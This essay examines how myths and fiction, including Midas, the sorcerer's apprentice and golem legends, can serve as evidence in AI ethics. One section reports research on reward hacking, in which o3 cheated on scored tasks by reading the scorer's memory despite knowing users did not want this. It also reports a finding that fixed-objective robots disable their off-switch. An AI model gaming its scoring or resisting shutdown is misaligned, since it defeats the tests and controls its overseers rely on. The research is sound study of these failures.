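# Myth and literature as evidence in AI ethics: what stories can and cannot show

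## What it means to use a story as evidence about AI

People told stories about artificial servants and thinking machines long before anyone could build one, and those stories now turn up in arguments about real AI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the story of King Midas to explain how a machine might do harm by pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat. The European Parliament opened a 2017 resolution on the law of robotics with a reference to *Frankenstein*. People who first hear that some researchers think AI could be dangerous often bring up *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity.

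Much of the argument is about alignment, which means that an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend or value. Many of the systems in question are language models, which engineers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Neither *Frankenstein* nor *The Terminator* is about a language model, and the Midas story has no machine in it. Whether that matters depends on why someone cites the story. Russell wants to explain a kind of mistake, so it doesn't matter whether Midas ever lived. The newcomer's question is harder to interpret, because it could be a request for clarification, a forecast, or a polite way of suggesting that the whole worry comes from films.

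### Five claims a story might support

Take a single story. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and gave the world the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers and sells them everywhere, until the workers rise up and kill every human being but one. Someone could cite the play in support of at least five claims:

1. A claim about machines: artificial workers, once they are capable enough, will turn on their owners.
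2. A claim about the people who tell the story: Czech audiences just after the First World War and the Russian Revolution were uneasy about factories and about revolt from below.
3. A claim that an idea is clear, or possible: a catastrophe could come about without a villain, because every owner and every government had an ordinary reason to buy more robots.
4. A moral judgement: it is wrong to build beings that can suffer and then treat them as equipment. (The engineers in the play plan to give robots pain so that they will damage themselves less at work.)
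5. A claim about the story's own effects: the play and its many imitators led people to picture AI as a workforce of manufactured humanoids.

These claims need different kinds of support. A historian who wants to know what worried Prague in 1921 would find Čapek's play useful, but would also want the reviews and some idea of who bought tickets. One coherent example can be enough to show that an idea hangs together, though a playwright can skip steps that an engineer would have to fill in, and Čapek never explains how his robots work. An invented case may support a moral judgement as well as a real one does. Philosophers often use invented cases, and the usual worry is that the author has arranged the details to make one answer feel inevitable. A claim about a story's effects needs surveys or experiments on audiences, and it doesn't matter whether the plot is true.

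The play is very weak evidence for the remaining claim, the one about machines. People go wrong when they treat support for one of these claims as support for another. For example, a theatregoer may be rightly moved by the treatment of the robots, then take the play as a forecast of what real machines will do.

### How far a story should move a belief

Evidence is anything that should change how probable a claim seems, and probability theory has a measure for the size of the change. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, first turn the probability of the claim into odds, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then multiply:

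new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American death statistics. A person chosen at random from those alive in the United States on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying during the year. Being at least 75 was about ten times as probable among those who died that year as among those who survived it, so learning that the person was that old raises the odds of death about tenfold and the probability to about 8%.

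Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems will one day revolt against human control, which makes the odds 1 to 9, and then notices how many novels and films tell of such a revolt. These stories should raise the estimate only if they would be more probable in a world where revolt is likely than in one where it is not. But plots need conflict, which a machine that works correctly does not supply. Writers could also draw on slave revolts, strikes and disobedient children, none of which depend on any fact about computers. If writers would tell of robot revolt equally often in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many stories there are and however good they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "fictional evidence" for invented events that people treat as if somebody had observed them.

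If writers are slightly sensitive to the truth, the ratio might be 1.1. A belief held at 10% would then have odds of 1.1 to 9, or a probability of about 11%. A ratio of 10, the strength of the age evidence in the death statistics, would have raised it to about 53%.

The likelihood ratio is low because a rival explanation, that audiences like revolts, predicts the stories just as well. The central idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* is that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and the existence of robot films does nothing to undermine this one. Someone could still defend a ratio above 1, since a novelist who spends a year among engineers may pick up real signs of trouble and work them into a plot, which would then depend a little on the facts. But what the engineers saw would be better evidence, and it would make more sense to ask them.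 Writers who lived before the computer had no such engineers to learn from, although their stories may still hold something true about servants, wishes or power in general.

Many stories that are each weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent of one another, but they rarely are. Twenty-five independent stories with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds almost elevenfold, raising a probability of 10% to about 55%. But screenwriters borrow from films they have seen, and if twenty-four of the stories copy the plot of the first, they add no further evidence.

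The stories people encounter are also not a fair sample. *Travelling Tales* (Morgan, 2026) examines how researchers' own accounts of their findings reach policymakers, and Morgan suspects that surprise helps some of them spread. In one of her cases, from the late 1980s, Charles Baden-Fuller and John Stopford asked why no single giant producer of washing machines had taken over the European market, as the economics of mass production seemed to predict. They concluded that buyers in different countries wanted different machines. The French wanted top-loaders because they had small bathrooms, the Germans wanted high spin speeds, and the Italians did not much care about spinning because they dried their washing in the sun. *The Economist* reported this careful research with an engaging cartoon and later cited it as a reason why there could never be a single European market. From there it reached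 Parliament. If surprise helps determine which true accounts politicians hear, it presumably also helps determine which invented ones people remember.

Robot films can still be evidence for other claims, such as the claim that many cinemagoers enjoy being frightened by machines. If that were false, studios would have lost money and stopped making such films, so decades of them are far more probable if the claim is true.

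### Interpretation and comparison

People need to know what a story is about before they can quantify its weight as evidence, and those who quote stories in arguments often misunderstand them. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpreting texts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fields such as theology, law and medicine have traditionally relied on it.

A legal example shows most of what using a story as evidence involves. In 1995 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court, writing about the separation of powers, quoted a line from Robert Frost's 1914 poem "Mending Wall": "Good fences make good neighbors." On its own the line recommends walls, but in the poem it is the opinion of the narrator's neighbour, who will not think past his father's saying. The narrator is helping him rebuild the wall between their properties and doubts that they need one. *Hermeneutics*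 (Inwood, 1998) describes the hermeneutic circle, the idea that we cannot understand the whole without the parts, or the parts without the whole. Context also matters, since the proverb was older than Frost and his first readers could hear it as a common saying. Later readings matter too, as when Justice Stephen Breyer answered Scalia in the same case by quoting the narrator's doubts, and both opinions are now part of the poem's history. Inwood also raises the worry that any interpretation may be arbitrary or endlessly open to revision, because all readers bring presuppositions. The Frost case suggests that the text sets some limits, since readers can argue about whether the narrator is right, but someone who thinks he begins by praising walls has misread the poem.

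The comparative method sets stories from different peoples or periods side by side to explain their similarities and differences. The Babylonian *Epic of Gilgamesh* and the Book of Genesis both have a divine warning, a great boat, and a survivor who releases birds to look for dry land. Peoples who live beside rivers could easily come up with a flood on their own, and a boat more or less follows from the flood. The birds are much harder to explain as coincidence, which is a large part of why scholars think the Hebrew writers knew some version of the Mesopotamian story. Flood stories also differ in why the flood comes. In Genesis God sends it because people are wicked, whereas in *Atrahasis*, another Babylonian poem, the chief god sends it because their noise keeps him awake. Two similar stories count as closer to one piece of evidence than two if one people borrowed from the other. If both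 peoples came up with the story separately because they lived on flood plains, the similarity is evidence about life on flood plains.

### Storylistening

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, think governments should consider stories in a much more organised way. They call this practice "storylistening", which is also the title of their 2021 book. *Storylistening* (Dillon and Craig, 2022), a commentary in the *Journal of the British Academy*, describes the aim as gathering "narrative evidence" that can inform decisions alongside scientific evidence. They name four things that stories do for a group trying to reason together.

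Stories offer points of view, and so affect which questions people think to ask. In their 2021 *Storylistening* post for the London School of Economics, Craig and Dillon give the example of fiction about alien minds. Some of it explores intelligence spread across many parts, which they think matters more for policy than the humanoid robots that dominate public discussion. They do not claim that novels make readers kinder. Dillon reviewed that evidence in *The Function of Stories*, an early paper for the project, and found a correlation between reading fiction and understanding other minds, but no proof that reading causes that understanding. A much-publicised 2013 experiment that seemed to prove this had failed to replicate.

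Stories also help form collective identities. Dillon and Craig write that stories influence AI researchers' choice of career and research topic, and how their community thinks about ethics.

Stories can also serve as models. Jane Austen's novels show a modern reader some of the rules of middle-class life in early nineteenth-century England. Like any model, they leave things out, including the wars and the colonies. *Storylistening* explains how stories work as models using an account from the philosophy of science called DEKI (denote, exemplify, key and impute), according to James Eric Siburt's 2023 review for the British Society for Literature and Science. *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, denotes a part of English society. It exemplifies certain features: Mr Bennet's daughters cannot inherit his estate, so their future income depends on whom they marry. A key translates these into features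 the society might have had, such as daughters generally depending on marriage where property passed to male heirs. The reader then imputes the translated feature to the real society, and a historian can check whether it was there. The key is the difficult part because, unlike a map's scale, it isn't printed with the work.

The remaining function is anticipation, which for Dillon and Craig means preparing for a range of futures more than predicting one. They cite Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, a 1957 novel about the aftermath of nuclear war. They say it informed US policy in the 1960s, along with Herman Kahn's calculations of death rates.

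Dillon, Craig and Tasker (2026), in *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, distinguish storylistening, which aims to inform, from the more familiar political use of storytelling to persuade. A minister who opens a speech with a killer robot wants agreement, while an adviser who collects forty robot stories to see what they all leave out is trying to learn something. The difference matters because a story can persuade people of a belief even when its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that it provides no evidence for that belief. Dillon describes experiments by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock in which the readers most absorbed in a story held beliefs closest to those in it, whether the story was labelled fact or fiction. Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers argue back less.

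In another *Storylistening* piece from 2022, for Cambridge's Bennett Institute, Dillon and Craig make clear that looking at one story is not enough. Russell's use of Midas would therefore not qualify, nor would the newcomer's use of *Terminator*. The expert reader has to survey the stories relevant to a decision, work out how the dominant ones function, and notice which are missing. On AI, for instance, Dillon and Craig want the stories of people who expect it to change their jobs set beside those of well-known entrepreneurs. The expert also has to judge a story's "metonymic legitimacy", their term for whether its particular details support the general point someone wants to draw from it. Siburt notes a further caution in the book, that researchers can be locked into their own identities and miss the resulting bias.

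For everyone else, Dillon and Craig recommend a basic narrative literacy. Their test case is the red-eyed Terminator that often illustrates news about AI. Some people dismiss the image as irrelevant because it is fiction. Others decide that it distorts the debate, or that it is a metaphor for fear of unstoppable malign powers. Dillon and Craig think people reach all of these conclusions before asking any questions. That seems right, although a researcher could at least test whether the image distorts the debate.

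They say outright that a story does not provide scientific knowledge. It allows "surrogative reasoning", thinking about one thing by way of a stand-in, and they suggest that for some complex systems stories may be the only way for a group to do this. They support its value largely with cases. For example, Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, took from the film *Contagion* the importance of an early vaccine strategy. This is good evidence that a film can influence a minister, but much weaker evidence that films improve ministers' decisions, since a film with a bad lesson might have impressed him just as much. *Contagion* plausibly led him to consider the question sooner, which is useful, but he still needed people who knew about vaccines to answer it.

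The claim that fiction anticipates events has a similar gap. Craig and Dillon point out that Don DeLillo and others were writing in the 1990s about a financial fragility that became obvious a decade later. After a crash, it is easy to find a novelist who saw it coming. To judge what such a novel was worth as evidence at the time, we would need to count the novels about financial ruin that no crash followed, and their post doesn't include that count.

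The deepest disagreement is likely to be over models. Dillon and Craig argue that any scientific model is itself a form of fiction, because it represents the world only indirectly. That is true, but climate scientists check their models against past temperatures before trusting their predictions, and nobody has a comparable routine for a science fiction novel. Dillon and Craig reply that the humanities have their own guarantees of rigour, including close attention to the object of study, peer review and challenge from other scholars. These are good guarantees that an expert has read the novel well. Moving from a good reading to a true statement about the world requires the key from the DEKI account, and for that the scholar needs knowledge of the world as well as of the book. Dillon and Craig accept that some of the causal models in stories are wrong and that some cannot be assessed at all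 using other forms of evidence, so they insist that storylistening works only as part of a wider body of evidence.

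## King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice as models of a badly stated goal

Russell uses King Midas to explain what researchers call a misspecified objective, a goal given to a machine that leaves out something its makers care about. Mathematicians have proved that such a goal leads to harm under certain conditions, and experimenters have measured something close to it, so readers can compare these findings with what the story contributed.

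### Wiener's broom and Russell's variables

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made the argument half a century before Russell. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he worried mostly about speed. Machines act faster than people can follow, so by the time anyone understands what a machine is doing, it may be too late to object. He knew of checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

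Wiener illustrates a badly stated goal with the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

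Wiener then discusses W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener concludes that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

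Wiener feared a machine that had the wrong purpose and that nobody could stop. A wrong purpose is usually just a nuisance if someone can correct the machine in time, and being unable to stop a machine does no harm if its purpose is right. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener explains why automation makes the combination more likely. People normally get what they want by feedback, checking how things are going and turning back if they don't like it. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless there were a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. His most serious example was a machine trained on war games. If its programmers define victory without mentioning the survival of their own side, it may choose a victory in which their own side dies.

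He also made the bolder claim that the stories themselves are part of humanity's accumulated common sense. They may be when they concern greed or dangerous servants, but not when they concern machines, no matter how many peoples tell stories of wishes that go wrong.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) puts the idea in mathematical terms. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. The result may be terrible if people care about one of those variables. Russell says this is essentially the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas.

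An optimiser can push a variable to an extreme value when its objective leaves that variable out. Suppose a company sets a route planner to minimise delivery time, and the objective doesn't include how fast the vans pass a school. If going slightly faster saves a second, the planner scores better with each increase in speed until the engine or the road sets a limit. This endangers children without any intent to harm them, because the objective doesn't account for their safety.

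In the longer passage of AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell also expects any sufficiently capable system to prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has. The Midas myth can't illustrate this premise, because the golden touch does nothing to stop Midas from washing it off.

### The tales in their own texts

Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, which Brookes More translated in 1922, does not include the daughter whom many people remember Midas turning to gold. Midas returns Silenus to his foster-son, the god Bacchus, who offers the king any reward he likes. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold, and Bacchus grants the wish, though he is sorry about the choice. Midas tries his new power on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some wheat and an apple, and every result delights him. He discovers the problem only when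 he sits down to eat and his food turns to gold. After he admits his fault, Bacchus sends him to wash at the source of the river Pactolus, and the power passes into the water. Midas then goes to live in the woods, where Apollo gives him ass's ears for preferring Pan's music to his own.

More than three centuries before Ovid, Aristotle asked in the *Politics* how coin can be real wealth if a man can have plenty of it and still die of hunger, like Midas in the fable. In his version, no god rescues Midas. He adds that running a household has a natural limit, because a family needs only so much, while people who pursue coin for its own sake go on without limit. Aristotle was writing about trade, but of all these texts his is the closest to the modern worry, because it describes people who treat coin as the measure of wealth and keep accumulating it long after it has stopped being useful.

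Midas's daughter comes from Hawthorne's *The Golden Touch*, a retelling for children published in 1852. Hawthorne admits that she is a girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of", and names her Marygold. His Midas hoards gold to leave to her, then turns her to gold by touching her, though river water later restores her. Hawthorne also has the magical stranger ask Midas whether he is sure the gift will satisfy him and whether he will ever regret it, and Midas can't imagine why he would.

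The apprentice's story first appears in *The Lover of Lies*, a satire that Lucian wrote in Greek in the second century AD. A sceptic called Tychiades describes a visit to the house of Eucrates, where philosophers are trading tales of ghosts and miracle cures. Eucrates claims that he once travelled in Egypt with a magician who could turn a pestle into a servant. He overheard the spell and set the pestle to carrying water, but could not make it stop. He chopped it in two with an axe, which gave him two water carriers, and only the magician's return saved the house. Tychiades doesn't believe the story, and Lucian is making fun of educated people who do. Anyone who cites the pestle as ancient wisdom about automation is therefore trusting a character whom Lucian presents as a fool. Goethe left out the philosophers when he turned the story into a ballad in 1797, and Wiener retells Goethe's version.

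The best version to cite depends on the argument. Ovid's is enough to show that a wish can leave out something vital, but it is a poor choice for an argument about irreversible catastrophe, since Midas notices his mistake at the next meal and gets it undone. Aristotle's starving king or Jacobs's dead son would be better. Hawthorne's version is needed to show that one person's badly stated goal can harm people who had no say in it. Russell seems to have had this version in mind when he told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that a good robot would ask Midas whether he meant to include his "food, drink, and relatives". The apprentice's story mainly supports the argument about control. Wanting water is reasonable, and although "until the jar is full" would have helped, Eucrates's main problem was that he had no way to stop the pestle.

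Some of Wiener's tales don't fit his argument well. He includes the fisherman and the genie, from the *Arabian Nights*, among stories in which magic grants wishes literally. But that genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman hasn't wished for anything. "The Monkey's Paw" is a doubtful fit too, because a holy man made the paw to teach people not to defy fate. He meant the wishes to go badly, while the AI argument is about harm that nobody intends.

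### How to test an argument by analogy

To argue by analogy is to infer that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the likenesses between two things from the causal connections within each of them. In one of her examples, sound is compared with light, so that echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness, and pitch to colour. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light must also travel through some medium, as sound travels through air, and they spent decades looking for it. The inference failed even though the likenesses were real, because sound is a movement of the air itself and light turned out not to be a movement of any material.

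Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), requires anyone who offers an analogy to explain how the known features produce the outcome in the familiar case. They must also give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and check for a difference that would break it.

Here is the mapping for Midas:

| In Ovid's story | In the machine case | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
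| Midas chooses the wish | Engineers choose the objective | Good, though engineers work in teams and can revise it |
| He asks that all he touches become gold | They write a goal or a scoring rule | Fair, though much of a modern system's behaviour comes from training examples |
| Bacchus grants the wish by magic | An optimisation process pursues the goal | Poor, since the process has no view about the wish and Bacchus regrets it |
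| Food and wine turn to gold | The machine sacrifices something the goal leaves out | Good, but only if the two compete |
| Midas tests twigs and apples | Engineers test the system before release | Good |
| Bacchus lets him wash the touch away | Operators switch off or retrain the system | Depends on whether they notice in time, and whether they still can |

Midas has to touch food to eat it, whatever he touches becomes gold, and he can't live on gold. He comes to harm because his wish conflicts with a need he forgot to mention, and because the power he is given makes no exceptions. The analogy works only if optimisation does the same thing. Getting more of what the machine was asked for must mean getting less of something valuable that the request left out, and the machine must keep going after the loss outweighs the gain.

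Midas tested his gift, just as any sensible company would test a powerful system before releasing it, so testing alone does not make the two cases different. He even tried it on wheat and an apple, but he noticed no problem because he was admiring them, not eating them. Tests protect people only if they resemble the way the thing will be used. Engineers do have an advantage over Midas, since they can run thousands of tests and change the system after each one.

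Wiener, defending a comparison between the reproduction of machines and that of living things, thought it just as dangerous to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one on too little evidence. That seems too generous to whoever proposes the analogy. Saying that AI is like Midas takes one sentence, but showing that it isn't could take years, so Bartha is right to demand that the proposer show a causal connection. Someone has already done this for the Midas analogy.

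### Ten units and three goods

Suppose a household has ten units of resources to divide among food, sleep and gold, and that the value it gets is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. Square roots grow more and more slowly, so the first unit of anything is worth more than the tenth. An even split gives

3 × √(10/3) ≈ 5.5

which is the best the household can do. A machine told to maximise gold, and nothing else, puts all ten units there:

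√10 + √0 + √0 ≈ 3.2

In Russell's terms, n is 3 and k is 1. The machine has set the two variables missing from its instructions to zero, and the household has lost over 40% of the value it could have had. If the instructions mention gold and food but omit sleep, the machine gives five units to each of the two it was given, and the household loses less, with a value of about 4.5.

The machine can also make things better before it makes them worse, so someone who judged it by its early work would approve of it. Suppose the household starts with two units in each good and four idle, for a value of about 4.2. The machine first puts the idle units into gold, which raises the value to about 5.3. After that, it can get more gold only by taking units from food and sleep, and the value falls towards 3.2 while the machine's own score keeps rising.

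The harm in this example depends on two assumptions. If value were simply the total number of units, ten units of gold would be as good as any other division of ten units among gold, food and sleep. And if gold used resources that food and sleep couldn't use, making more gold wouldn't reduce either.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version of the Midas problem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes draw on a shared budget, and each has a lowest possible level. The machine's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score step by step. Under these conditions, if the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest level.

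They also work out when the person's total value eventually falls below any given level. That can't happen in the household example, because a square root is never less than zero. But suppose the value of each good is the logarithm of its amount, which falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. An even split is then worth about 3.6. With only a hundredth of a unit left in each of food and sleep, the total is about −6.9, and with a ten-thousandth it is about −16. The logarithm is arguably a better model of starvation than the square root, since no amount of gold makes up for having nothing to eat.

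Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave the attributes outside its objective unchanged. In the household, this would stop the machine once it had used the idle units, at a value of 5.3, close to the best possible. But someone has to be able to define "unchanged" for everything that matters. The second is for the person to keep updating the objective as the work goes on. Wiener's handle in the car served much the same purpose.

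The theorem describes a machine that actually optimises the objective it was given and keeps doing so. It can't show whether the systems companies build work this way.

### Would a capable machine understand the request?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker says he thinks the scenario undermines itself. He considers an AI that floods a town while pursuing its goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam, and another that turns the universe into paper clips. He says these stories require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains that still makes elementary blunders of misunderstanding. Pinker counts balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence, so he thinks a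 machine without these abilities wouldn't be very intelligent.

The disagreement was already under way in November 2014, when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the economic effects of belief in AI to those of religion in *The Myth Of AI*, on the website Edge.org. Russell's Midas passage appeared among the replies, and Pinker replied too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had misunderstood the standard case for worrying.

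Pinker is right about much of this. Conn imagines a household robot that finds no meat in the kitchen and cooks the cat. Today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about people and their pets, and one planning dinner would be very unlikely to suggest cooking the cat. Stories about genies and brooms that take every word literally are a bad guide to such systems.

But his objection treats understanding a request as the same thing as acting on that understanding. Ovid's Bacchus understands that the wish will hurt Midas and grants it anyway. A few pages earlier, arguing against the fear that AI will want to dominate us, he himself says that goals are separate from intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring a desire to do what the user meant either, so somebody has to build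 that desire in.

Russell told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but "not ground truth". In his method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's only purpose is to satisfy a person whose preferences it doesn't know, and it learns them by watching her. His group found that in their model a robot with a fixed objective will disable its off-switch. A robot that is uncertain about the objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a human who reaches for it is giving the robot information about what she wants. The robot also has to ask good questions. Hawthorne's stranger asks Midas if he is sure, which makes no difference, whereas Russell's robot raises a specific consequence of the wish by mentioning lunch.

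### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on without doing the intended task. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research problems. On a much larger collection of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%). METR suggested that o3 might have cheated more on the research problems partly because it could see their scoring code. One of these problems required a fast program for a calculation. o3's code instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned it as its own result.

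METR also asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This is a serious problem for Pinker's objection, because the model had the understanding that he thought would prevent the problem, and it cheated anyway. Explicit instructions didn't reliably help. When METR added instructions not to cheat on one task, o3 still cheated in most of its attempts.

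Better wording sometimes works. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring those instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of realistic tasks. On a set of simpler problems, a stricter instruction nearly eliminated its cheating.

Pinker can still point out that these failures were small and that researchers caught them by testing, which is how he expects engineers to make AI safe. The experiments show that a machine able to understand a request won't necessarily carry it out, but they don't show that a more capable system would do something catastrophic. Getting from a faked programming result to Russell's larger fear requires his other premise, about systems that protect themselves and acquire resources.

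The fault also lies in a different place than in the story. Midas made a foolish wish, whereas METR's researchers made a sensible request, and o3 could report what they meant. The most likely source of the behavior is training, which rewards a model for a high score whether or not it has done the work. The person who later types the request has no control over that. o3 is therefore more like Aristotle's merchant, who accumulates money because he has learned to count it, than like Ovid's Midas.

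The Midas story gave Wiener and Russell a quick way to separate what people ask for from what they want. Wiener was using wish tales to describe this kind of failure when the best learning machines played checkers, but it took experiments like METR's to show that machines actually fail this way. An engineer who knew only the Midas story would probably try to word the goal more carefully. After reading METR's report, the engineer would also look closely at how the model was trained and scored.

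## The Golem of Prague and the history of a legend's meaning

The golem is an artificial man in Jewish legend, usually formed from clay and brought to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, makes a golem to protect the Jews of the ghetto, but it later goes on a rampage until he stops it. This version appeals to people who write about AI because it includes a powerful servant and a way to stop it. But the legend is more than a thousand years older than its connection with Prague, and the golem did no harm for most of that time.

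### A silent man in the Talmud

The legend begins in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and discussion that took shape by about the sixth century. In the tractate Sanhedrin (65b), Rava, a leading rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) gives Zeira's response as "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" Two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, make a calf and eat it.

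The only thing that goes wrong is that the man can't speak. Nobody openly blames Rava, and Zeira doesn't explain why he destroys the man. In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, the political scientist Charles Rubin (2013) notes that the surrounding discussion concerns forbidden magic. He thinks the man's silence may mean that Rava was not perfectly righteous, or that righteous people can do less than Rava claimed. Zeira sounds much more like an accuser in the translation in Ben-Chaim's *Talmudic Metaphors*, which has "sorcerers" where the Posen Library has "colleagues".

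### Medieval instructions

The passage about Rava doesn't use the word "golem". A form of the word appears in Psalm 139, where it seems to mean an embryo or something unfinished. Medieval writers used it for artificial men and explained how to make them. They drew on the Book of Creation, an obscure ancient work about the power of letters. An essay in the Jewish journal Sapir (2023) quotes a thirteenth-century commentary in which the makers knead a creature from virgin earth, bury it, and circle it while reciting 221 alphabets. The essay compares such texts to a programmer's manual because success depends on entering the right letters, which in Hebrew are also numbers.

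Programmers usually want their programs to do something, but most of these mystics apparently had no task for a golem. According to *Brave New Golems* in the Jewish Review of Books, Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, thought that the ritual was a spiritual exercise and that the golem returned to dust as soon as its makers had finished. Moshe Idel's 1990 survey of the sources also found that the overwhelming majority of a large group of them gave the golem no practical use. Rubin extends this to the whole tradition and adds that the golem is rarely dangerous.

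These writers worried more about the maker. In one unusual story, the prophet Jeremiah makes a golem that can speak, and it rebukes him because people will now say that he is the only God in the world. Jeremiah accepts the blame and concludes that people should study how to make a golem but not make one. In a prayer book of 1560, which the online library Sefaria quotes in translation, the limit is different. People can learn to create a creature, but only God can give it speech.

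### The golem that grew too large

In 1674 Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, described the golems that Polish Jews were said to keep as household servants. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* quotes his letter. The golem understands orders but can't speak, and it grows every day. The word *emeth*, "truth", is on its forehead. When it gets too big, the family rubs out the first letter, leaving *meth*, "dead", and it collapses into clay.

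Elias, the chief rabbi of Chełm in the sixteenth century, supposedly waited until his golem had grown too tall for him to reach the letter on its forehead. He told it to take off his shoes and erased the letter when it bent down, but the clay fell and crushed him. His descendant Jacob Emden later recorded a milder version, in which the rabbi escapes with cuts and bruises.

The historian Hillel Kieval dates the idea that golems are dangerous to the seventeenth century. Elias's golem is dangerous, but it doesn't rebel. It obeys its last order, and he dies because he waited too long to stop it. The story would suit an argument that operators should test an off-switch while they can still reach it, but it is a poor choice for arguing that machines will turn on their makers.

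Culture.pl also tells of a golem in Drahichyn, in what is now Belarus, that lit stoves on the Sabbath, when religious law forbade Jews to do so. Its maker, Rabbi Dovid Yaffe, gave it orders a day in advance. According to the story, a mistake in one of those orders led it to burn down the town in 1800. Of the golem stories, this one is most like Russell's Midas because the harm comes from a faulty instruction, but it is a single family's tradition and can't represent the whole legend.

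### Rabbi Loew's forgetfulness

In *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, the historian Shnayer Leiman (2002) found no evidence from Loew's lifetime that he made a golem. (Maharal is a Hebrew title for Loew.) Loew never mentions one in his many books, and neither do his disciples or his epitaph. Yedidia Weil, a Talmudist from Prague who died in 1805, listed famous golems and left Loew's out. Leiman thinks people were probably telling the story by the second half of the eighteenth century and dates its first appearance in print to 1837.

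Scholars have since found the legend in Joseph Seligmann Kohn's *Der jüdische Gil Blas* (1834), a comic novel about Jewish life, in a long footnote about Prague's Old-New Synagogue. *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), a post on the blog On the Main Line, argued for this date. A commenter objected that a review from September 1834 doesn't mention the golem, so the legend might have been added in a later edition. But a reviewer could easily have passed over a footnote, and Dekel and Gurley's *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025) also traces the legend to the 1834 novel.

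In Kohn's version, Rabbi Loew puts a different talisman in the golem's mouth each evening. One Friday he goes to the synagogue and forgets to change it. The golem thinks his forgetfulness has freed it from service and makes such an uproar that the building shakes. Loew orders the congregation to stop singing, because the Sabbath can't begin until they finish the psalm. He then goes home and changes the talisman, and the golem comes to its senses.

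This golem does run amok. Loew is at fault, but he fixes the problem in a quarter of an hour, and nobody destroys the golem. Kohn tells the story to explain why the synagogue recites the psalm twice on Friday evenings, and he doesn't draw a lesson from it about artificial servants.

*How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) describes how nineteenth-century writers moved to Prague a legend that had been told about various rabbis in various places. Jacob Grimm published the Polish story in 1808 without naming a rabbi or a city. By 1847, Leopold Weisel's version, in a popular anthology of Bohemian Jewish tales, had made Prague and Rabbi Loew nearly standard in the legend.

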